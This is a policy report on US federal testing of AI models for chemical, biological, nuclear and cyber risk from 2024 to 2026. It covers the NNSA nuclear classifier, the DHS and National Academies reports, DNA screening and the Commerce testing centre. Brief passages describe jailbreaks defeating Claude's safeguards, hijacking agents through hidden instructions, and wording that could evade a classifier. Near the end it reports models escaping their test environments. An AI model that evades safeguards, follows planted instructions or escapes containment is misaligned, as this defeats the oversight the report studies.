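| 0.1% | 100 | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 4.5% | 4,500 | 0.4% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, most flags would be mistakes, so a person or another system has to check them. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those discussions. Anthropic corrected the errors with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together, which provides more context.

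The 94.8% detection rate may overstate the share of concerning conversations that the classifier catches in use. Anthropic ran it on only part of Claude's traffic and did not specify how much. If it covered half, it would flag about 47% of concerning conversations. Anthropic and NNSA also used the test results to improve the classifier and then tested it again. If the final score came from prompts that had already guided those improvements, it is probably too high.

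Anthropic reports that the classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from outside the test set, which some of its own red-teamers sent to Claude without knowing about the classifier. This one result is encouraging, but an attacker would try to look innocent. An attacker who found wording that the classifier does not recognise could keep using it, so repeated conversations would not necessarily give the classifier more chances to catch them.

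These figures show how well the classifier agrees with NNSA's judgement about which conversations are worrying, but not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon (its "uplift"). NNSA examined that question through red-teaming, and the results are secret.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA. That would be useful because an attacker can try another chatbot if Claude refuses, but it would do little about models with public weights.

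### The strategy of October 2025

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), published nine months after the revocation, confirms that the department still considered testing AI for nuclear risks part of its role. It reports that NNSA has developed a red-teaming capability to study how a model could help a non-state group or a country develop an early nuclear weapon capability. This threat model is broader than that of most biology tests, which assume a novice, because it includes governments that have scientists and money and may need help with only a few difficult steps.

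The strategy also describes AI models built for nuclear nonproliferation work, which run in secure settings and help officials assess the nuclear risks of "external proprietary models". The department therefore appears to test commercial models, though the strategy doesn't name any.

But the red-teaming appears under recent achievements. The same chapter lists eight objectives, ranging from quantum computing to data centres, and none concerns testing whether outside models help people make weapons. The main chapters also do not describe a similar capability for biological or chemical weapons. The absence of such testing from the objectives suggests that department leaders had other priorities for AI, although an agency can continue a programme, especially a secret one, without listing it as an objective.

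### The Genesis Mission

Those priorities became clearer on 24 November 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14363. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), instructs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the government's supercomputers and scientific data, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to run research. The Biden administration had started in a similar direction. In July 2024, the department's *A New Frontier to Solidify Domestic Leadership* (2024) set out a plan for its laboratories to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems".

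The Genesis order requires the Department of Energy to vet users, control access to data and follow rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. These measures protect the platform from theft and misuse by outsiders. The order does not require anyone to test whether the models themselves could help someone make a weapon, and the mandatory annual reports cover matters such as computing, partnerships and scientific results.

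This gap is odd because the platform could produce models that need such tests. Its priority subjects include biotechnology and nuclear fission, and a model trained on the government's biological data might be more useful to an attacker than a general chatbot. The department could still test the Genesis models under its general authority, but the order does not require it to.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of scientific challenges for the programme of the same name, describes how the nuclear laboratories are expected to use AI to design weapon components faster, develop new ways to purify plutonium, trace the origin of nuclear material and detect secret weapons programmes abroad. All of these treat AI as a tool for NNSA's work rather than as the source of the threat. The same specialists could also be needed to test AI for nuclear risks, but the Genesis Mission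 gives their managers a presidential order only for using AI as a tool.

The laboratories also hold "AI Jam Sessions", where scientists try out companies' models, sometimes before release. Section 4.1(b) did not give the department this kind of early access. The sessions are meant to find research uses for the models, but a nuclear scientist who noticed a dangerous answer would presumably report it.

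### Testing for danger and testing for dependability

In April 2026, the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), electric utilities, equipment suppliers and others can upload a model they use or sell and test it with simulated attacks. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how likely it is to keep working when something fails. Users can also compare models to find the most robust one.

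If a utility uses a model to forecast electricity demand, an attacker who tampers with the model's input data might cause a false forecast and lead the utility to generate too little power. Mjölnir can help the utility find this weakness before it relies on the model. Testing the model for CBRN uplift would be pointless, because it contains no information about nerve agents. A chatbot, though, could resist every attack in Mjölnir's tests and still give excellent advice on making a weapon.

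The first kind of test asks whether a model is dependable enough to use, and the second whether it is dangerous in the wrong hands. Energy's programmes divide as follows:

| Programme | What Energy or its partner examines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA red-teaming, from April 2024 | Whether a company's model could help make a nuclear weapon | Finding danger |
| Nuclear classifier, announced August 2025 | Whether a filter recognises worrying conversations | Reducing danger |
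| Genesis Mission, from November 2025 | The order requires no tests for dangerous capabilities | Using AI for science |
| Mjölnir, launched April 2026 | Whether an energy-sector model resists attack and keeps working | Checking dependability |

Mjölnir examines what an attacker could do to a model that the power grid relies on, so it has more in common with the yearly infrastructure assessments under section 4.3 than with section 4.1(b). Section 4.1(b) mentioned threats to critical infrastructure and energy security, but it concerned what a model's outputs could do to the grid, for example by helping someone attack it.

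Utilities need this kind of testing, and it is easier to sustain politically because it helps companies adopt AI, which the Trump administration wants, and seldom requires classified information. But its growth should not count as evidence that the department is still testing for CBRN risk.

### Who owns the weapons tests now

NNSA has the clearest claim to the nuclear tests, and it needed no new instruction after January 2025 to keep working with Anthropic.

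Responsibility for biological and chemical tests has at least partly moved to the Department of Commerce. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the department's testing centre in June 2025, he gave it unclassified evaluations of risks including biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Energy could still do classified tests on the same subjects, but this change is not evidence that it does.

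The Department of Energy still claims to cover the full range of these risks. Its web page *What is Super Intelligence?*, online in November 2026, describes the department as "leading the way by developing adversarial testing" of models against CBRN threats and cyber threats to the power grid. The page does not name an office responsible for this work or give any results. It may also be an older page whose terms were updated without revising its claims, since most of the text uses "SI", for super intelligence, but "AI" still appears in a few places.

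It is unclear whether the testing has its own budget line, since neither this page nor the strategy's description of the red-teaming gives a figure. By contrast, Energy announced $293 million in competitive funding for 26 Genesis challenges. NNSA may pay for the tests from a larger programme, which would make them easy to continue or cut quietly. Bills in Congress would give Energy its own testing programme.

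The Department of Energy has published little. Anthropic, not NNSA, released the classifier's scores. The department has published the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, a method for judging how far to trust an AI system in work where errors could be disastrous, but that too concerns dependability.

The public record on the nuclear tests contains only the programme's existence and a general description of its purpose. The questions, answers and scores are secret. This secrecy is justified for anything that would show which answers are right, but it is harder to justify for facts such as how many models NNSA tested in a year, how many of those tests took place before release, and how much they cost. NNSA could publish these without helping anyone build a weapon, and Congress could then see whether the programme was growing or had nearly stopped.

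## The Department of Homeland Security and the biosecurity studies

The Department of Energy could keep testing models after January 2025 because it still had the specialists and the tools. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had less work to continue, because its main task on CBRN risk was to evaluate how people might misuse AI and report to the president, which it did in the spring of 2024. The Department of Defense had commissioned a biosecurity study from outside scientists. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order left both documents intact, but their advice would have an effect only if someone acted on it.

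### The Homeland Security report

DHS gave the job to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which worked on detecting and preparing for CBRN attacks. DHS (2024) announced the report on 29 April, two days after the deadline. According to MeriTalk, the 24-page text became public only in late June.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in an interview on Audioboom that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, as well as international allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) also lists the Department of Energy and outside model evaluators among the contributors. Neither account mentions DHS testing a model. The department seems to have based its evaluation mainly on asking people who had built or tested the models.

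DHS concluded that wide access to advanced AI could help attackers "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Laboratory access was still an obstacle, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports a concern that cloud labs, which run experiments customers order remotely, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed.

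FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the fullest account of the recommendations. Those on testing included:

- a standard set of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- a standard way for developers to give models to outside evaluators before release, and to report hazards afterwards;
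- training on real CBRN threats for evaluators who pass a background check or hold a security clearance;
- common guidance for federal agencies on what information about AI and CBRN to classify.

The training would have addressed a weakness. Callahan told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how". The thresholds are harder to assess because FedScoop could not tell what they would involve. A threshold for individual answers might measure uplift poorly.

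DHS also suggested keeping some data on what makes pathogens and toxins dangerous out of public databases, so that AI developers could not train on it. It noted that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research, but the recommendations FedScoop describes mostly extend voluntary commitments, and none would have let officials block a release.

### What happened to the office

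When Biden gave DHS the task, the office's legal authorisation was already due to expire on 21 December 2023. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023) describes a campaign to save the office. Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. The office survived, with just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

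In February 2025, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, began targeting the office's programme for detecting biological agents, according to a timeline in Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026). The office's former head publicly warned against dismantling it.

The DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office now appears to have closed. Coyle (2026) reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on his chemical-security blog, that DHS dispersed the office's functions, money and staff after Congress directed changes in the 2026 spending act. The training group went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A civil-service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led the office, and Coyle expects this to reduce its influence considerably.

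A federal spending record seems to contradict him, but it is weak evidence that the office still exists. On 23 June 2026, the White House budget office, OMB (2026), still listed the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office as part of DHS. But budget labels can be years out of date. The account in that record is still called "Federal Assistance, DNDO", after the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, which merged into the newer office eight years earlier, in 2018.

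It is unclear where the staff who worked on AI went, or whether anyone at DHS still does that work.

### Infrastructure assessments and the AI Safety and Security Board

DHS also received yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, which CISA coordinated. The second round was due eight days after the revocation. There is no public sign of a later round, although CISA has had a role in cyber testing since June 2026.

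On 29 April 2024, DHS published safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Biden's order gave White House officials 240 days after the guidelines were complete to coordinate work on making all or part of them mandatory. Counting from that date, the period ended on 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before Trump took office.

The order also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an AI Safety and Security Board, with experts from companies, universities and government. The board only gave advice on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, and had no power to test models or require others to test them.

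The board was an advisory committee under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, so the secretary could have kept it after the revocation. Instead, in January 2025 the department's new leadership dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which would have included this one. The date of the board's formal closure is unconfirmed. The act ends such committees after two years unless the secretary extends them, so without an extension the board would have expired by the spring of 2026.

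### The National Academies study

The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the study the Defense Department had commissioned, after Trump revoked the order that called for it.

The contract helps explain how the study outlived the order. The National Academies list the Department of Defense and the Army Research Office among the funders, under contract W911NF-23-D-0002. Under federal numbering rules, the "23" and the "D" indicate an indefinite-delivery contract from fiscal year 2023, and that fiscal year ended a month before Biden signed the order. Agencies use these contracts to buy work as they need it. Defense therefore seems to have commissioned the study under an existing agreement that did not depend on the order. It could probably still have cancelled, since federal contracts normally allow that, but the work was almost finished. The study draws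 on web sources consulted as late as 30 December 2024.

The committee, co-chaired by the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, concentrated on specialised biological tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, rather than chatbots. The study therefore includes little about whether a chatbot could help a novice in the laboratory.

The committee used the symbol ΔAI for the uplift that these tools provide. Biologists typically design something, build it, test it and learn from the result, and the committee found that AI adds most to thinking of ideas and designing. It then considered three possible misuses:

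| Misuse | What the committee concluded about existing tools |
|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other simple biomolecules | Possible, but the harm would probably be local |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Tools may model some relevant features, but data are scarce and the biology is complex |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset suitable for training one |

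In all three cases an attacker would still have to physically make what was designed, although better automated laboratories could make that easier. These conclusions are now nearly two years old, and the one about new viruses is especially likely to be out of date because the committee based it partly on a lack of data that researchers might since have collected.

The committee's main recommendation was an "if-then" strategy for deciding when to test. The Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce testing centre was then called, would watch for new data as well as new abilities. For example, if researchers established clear links between a virus's genetic sequence and its virulence, evaluators would check whether models could use those links to predict or design virulence.

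This could be a better trigger for biological models than the 2023 order's computing thresholds. A model cannot easily learn what makes a virus spread if nobody has the relevant data, however long its developer trains it. However, officials might not notice a dataset that a company or foreign government keeps private.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop someone from using a model whose weights are already public. A DNA supplier can still catch that person later through screening, which means checking the customer and comparing the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.

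The idea of nucleic acid screening predates the 2023 order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily.

Biden's science office released its screening framework on 29 April 2024. Suppliers could still choose whether to join, but scientists with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from those that did. Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, directing agencies to revise or replace the framework.

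The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares it with the framework:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | Screening system verified by NIST |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory | Covered their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
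| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

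NIST will also red-team the screening systems and suppliers. The 2023 order gave DHS the job of designing such stress tests. There is no public sign that DHS ran them, so the move to NIST may finally get the testing done. But NIST's duties depend on funding, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the money will come. He still calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

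Other scientists quoted there point to gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could buy pieces too short for screening from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening.

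The National Academies committee found that existing AI tools could design toxins that might evade screening, presumably because a redesigned molecule can work like the original without closely resembling any sequence on the screening list. NIST will have to include such designs in its tests, or a screening system could pass while missing the orders that AI makes most worrying.

Screening has unusually broad support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes its momentum partly to security concerns in both parties and to companies that want screening requirements written into law. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening (described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Their support may be sincere, but mandatory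 screening also suits them because DNA suppliers and their customers would do most of the work of complying. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to private buyers. Until one passes, a later president can weaken the policy as easily as Trump replaced the framework.

### Whether anyone followed the advice

A report survives a change of government better than a programme does, at least as a text. Its recommendations may not. These are the main ones from the two studies that concern testing or screening:

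| Source | Recommendation | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | Standard questions and thresholds for dangerous answers | Commerce has helped make a chemistry question set, but there is no public federal threshold |
| DHS | Outside evaluation before release | Leading developers give Commerce their models voluntarily |
| DHS | Threat training for vetted evaluators | NNSA uses its own cleared specialists, with no public sign of wider training |
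| National Academies | If-then monitoring of data and abilities | No public sign of a strategy |
| National Academies | Research on better DNA screening | NIST is to develop standards and test screening systems |

Even where something similar to what the reports advised did happen, the reports may not have caused it. NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, the month DHS finished its report, so NNSA cannot have been following the published advice. The new screening policy carries out Trump's order on biological research and builds on two decades of work by suppliers.

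In July 2026, the same order produced a policy on high-risk life-sciences research that covers some AI-designed pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify an organism from a computer-generated design and the result would count as dangerous gain of function, meaning work that makes an agent more harmful. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Scientists can therefore still build a model that designs such pathogens, and the policy does not fill the gap in model testing that DHS identified.

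DNA screening did better than the reports' other recommendations, even though Trump replaced the original framework. Suppliers already had screening methods, companies wanted common rules, and agencies could enforce those rules by withholding grants. DHS's recommendations had no comparable backing, and the office most likely to promote them has apparently closed. The Defense Department or the Commerce testing centre could still take on the National Academies' if-then strategy.

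## The Commerce Department's testing centre under three names

The Commerce Department's testing centre is the only federal body whose main work is testing companies' AI models. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It kept operating after the revocation of the 2023 order and later signed testing agreements with more companies. But in 2026 it lost two directors, and administration officials restricted what it could publish.

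### Where its authority comes from

Officials announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit in Britain, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* credits the 2023 order with establishing the institute, but the order does not mention it. The institute sat inside NIST and had an initial budget of $10 million. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took office in February 2024.

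In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to help develop voluntary standards for them. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore set up an office to test models without relying on the 2023 order, and the office kept its legal basis when Trump revoked that order.

Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so a commerce secretary can rename it or change its work without a vote. NIST is not a regulator, so the centre can test only models that companies choose to provide or have already made public.

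### The agreements and joint tests of 2024

On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. Both tests covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. Each institute ran its own tasks and compared the new model with models already on the market. That comparison could not measure how much more the new model would help someone than the internet alone.

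For part of the cyber test, the American institute used 40 public capture-the-flag puzzles. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of them, one puzzle fewer than the best of its comparison models (35%). o1 solved 45%, four puzzles more than the best of its comparison models (35%). With so few puzzles, the Claude result is a tie and o1's lead is only suggestive. The safeguards result was clearer. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) defeated Claude's built-in protections in most cases.

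The institutes published the Claude results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after that model's release, so outsiders could not use them to judge either model beforehand. The companies saw the findings first.

### What changed in June 2025

Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre in its title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", as ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes him. However, the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

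The new remit, as given on the centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps the core of the old work, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples omit nuclear and radiological weapons, perhaps because NNSA already tests for them. The word "demonstrable" favours risks that tests can show now over those that future models might pose.

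The bigger change was the work Lutnick added. The centre had to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' models, and track other countries' adoption of them. It also became industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and had to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Testing American models could conflict with opposing foreign regulation of them. If the centre found that an American model gave real help with a chemical weapon, it would strengthen the case for the foreign rules it is supposed to oppose.

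Axios had expected the centre to turn from safety to acceleration, but found that it continued to test models.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies that it recommended to federal agencies. The plan gave the centre several testing tasks:

- evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that know about CBRN and cyber risks;
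- build and update evaluations with the national security agencies and research institutions;
- assess the weaknesses and foreign influence that adversaries' AI systems might bring into critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results.

Lutnick had already asked for most of this, but the White House now endorsed it, which made the testing easier to defend inside an administration that had revoked the 2023 order. However, the plan provided no money, and the words "as appropriate" let officials withhold the Chinese results.

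### Testing a model that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the centre can test these models without an agreement. In September 2025 it published its first large comparison. The centre evaluated three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security flaws and censorship might pose risks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). It later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

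CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the centre's methods most clearly. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The centre downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly, then ran its own comparison with American models.

One of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones that its exploits reach. These are some of the results, in percent:

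| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, all four models score within five points of each other because the questions have become too easy to separate them. PortBench shows a large gap, and its tasks are not public, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own software benchmark the centre found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

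The centre combines the benchmarks using item response theory, the method that RAND's researchers used to compare biology questions. The method places every model on one scale, where a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 100 points ahead has odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance, and a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

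On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber ability, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier. That four-month lag fits AISI's estimate for open-weight models.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the centre and AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, this time only for cyber ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

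In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 averaged step 17 of 32 and completed the attack in one of ten runs. The leading American models averaged step 28.5. But Kimi K3 did slightly better on average than Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the second-best model on this test three months earlier. Attackers can now download a model with roughly that level of ability, and no company can recall the copies.

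Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The institutes ran only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The centre is supposed to help American technology dominate, so readers have a reason to be suspicious when it reports that Chinese models are behind. The GLM-5.2 assessment is not simple advocacy, though. The centre judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. (In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it.)

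The centre's comparison of safeguards needs careful interpretation because the models were tested under different conditions. The centre tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters that their companies run around them. It tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its own online service. This is the right comparison when considering an attacker who can download GLM-5.2, but it is less useful to a business choosing between two online services. The centre warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results.

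Small differences in the scores also deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later. The gap is larger than the stated standard error of 0.9 points would suggest, so the two tests probably used somewhat different settings.

A more serious limitation is that these evaluations reveal little about weapons. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. But the centre scored only whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently described a useless procedure would look as dangerous as one that described a working one. The assessment contains no test of chemical weapons, one of the three risks named in the remit.

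NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* criticises the centre for revealing little about how it evaluates models. The criticism is mostly unfair to the GLM-5.2 assessment, which describes nearly every benchmark and the computer settings. It is reasonable for the biology test, which gets two sentences, and for the many evaluations the centre has never published.

### The agreements of May 2026

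On 5 May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

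It also said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not define an evaluation, so a model tested on several subjects could count several times. It did not say how many evaluations took place before release or how many concerned CBRN weapons. Only a handful have led to detailed public reports, most of them on Chinese models.

Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. But Transformer's sources said in July that the centre was still testing models as before.

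### How voluntary access works

The companies frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre reached the American models through online services, so it did not need their weights. For the capability tests, the companies' system-level safeguards, such as filters that run around a model, were off, but the refusals trained into the models were still active. The American models' scores could therefore be slightly too low, because a model may have declined a task it could do.

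Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and a joint taskforce gives regular feedback. The new agreements also support testing in classified settings. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, writes that the centre has also worked on confidentiality. In March 2026 it partnered with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data private.

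Voluntary access has advantages: a company that trusts the centre may hand over an unprotected model earlier than any law would require, and may explain how the model works. But the company also decides which version to provide and for how long. Because it has no legal duty to cooperate, the centre cannot insist on more time if it finds something alarming on the last day of testing.

No one has to act on the centre's test results. In June 2026, the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that the centre's director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. The evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, which the president's senior advisers fought over.

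Transformer also compares the centre unfavourably with AISI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This suggests that AISI was more effective but doesn't prove it, because a company may credit one evaluator publicly and keep another's findings confidential.

### Two directors gone by July

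In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. Burns had a possible conflict of interest because he had just left one of the companies under test, but officials would have known about his background when they hired him.

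His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that a Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure, but according to NDTV the administration gave no reason. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

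The acting head can keep tests running, but he also has another agency to manage and probably has less standing to argue with the White House or negotiate with companies over access. NDTV notes that in July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, although the Commerce Department took part.

### What the publication halt covered

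On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the instruction is not public. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies implemented the order Trump had signed a week earlier, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in classified cyber tests. Officials may have wanted to settle what was secret before the centre published anything else.

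AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That is too broad. The following appeared after the June instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Does it contain test results? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 | Yes, for a Chinese model and several American ones |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI | Yes, mainly for Chinese models |
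| October | DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published with the centre | Yes, but Scale ran the tests |
| 16 October | Guidance on incidents during training and testing | No |

The centre seems to have stopped publishing its own model evaluations, except for two assessments of Chinese models in July. There is no public sign of a new evaluation since the Kimi K3 assessment. The instruction may have applied only to reviews of American models, or officials may have cleared the two Chinese assessments individually, but neither explanation is confirmed.

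The centre wrote the October guidance with the NSA and CISA after several models had escaped from their test environments that summer. The Vanguard USA describes ten voluntary practices. For example, a company should let an agent reach only approved network addresses, plant decoys that reveal when it has left its assigned area, and have a shutdown plan in case the monitoring fails. Companies should also report incidents and near-misses to the centre and the NSA. These practices would make cyber tests safer, but they don't measure how dangerous any particular model is.

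The assessments of Chinese models show that publishing overall scores need not help attackers. They included ExploitBench results for leading American models without revealing any exploits.

### Questions from Congress

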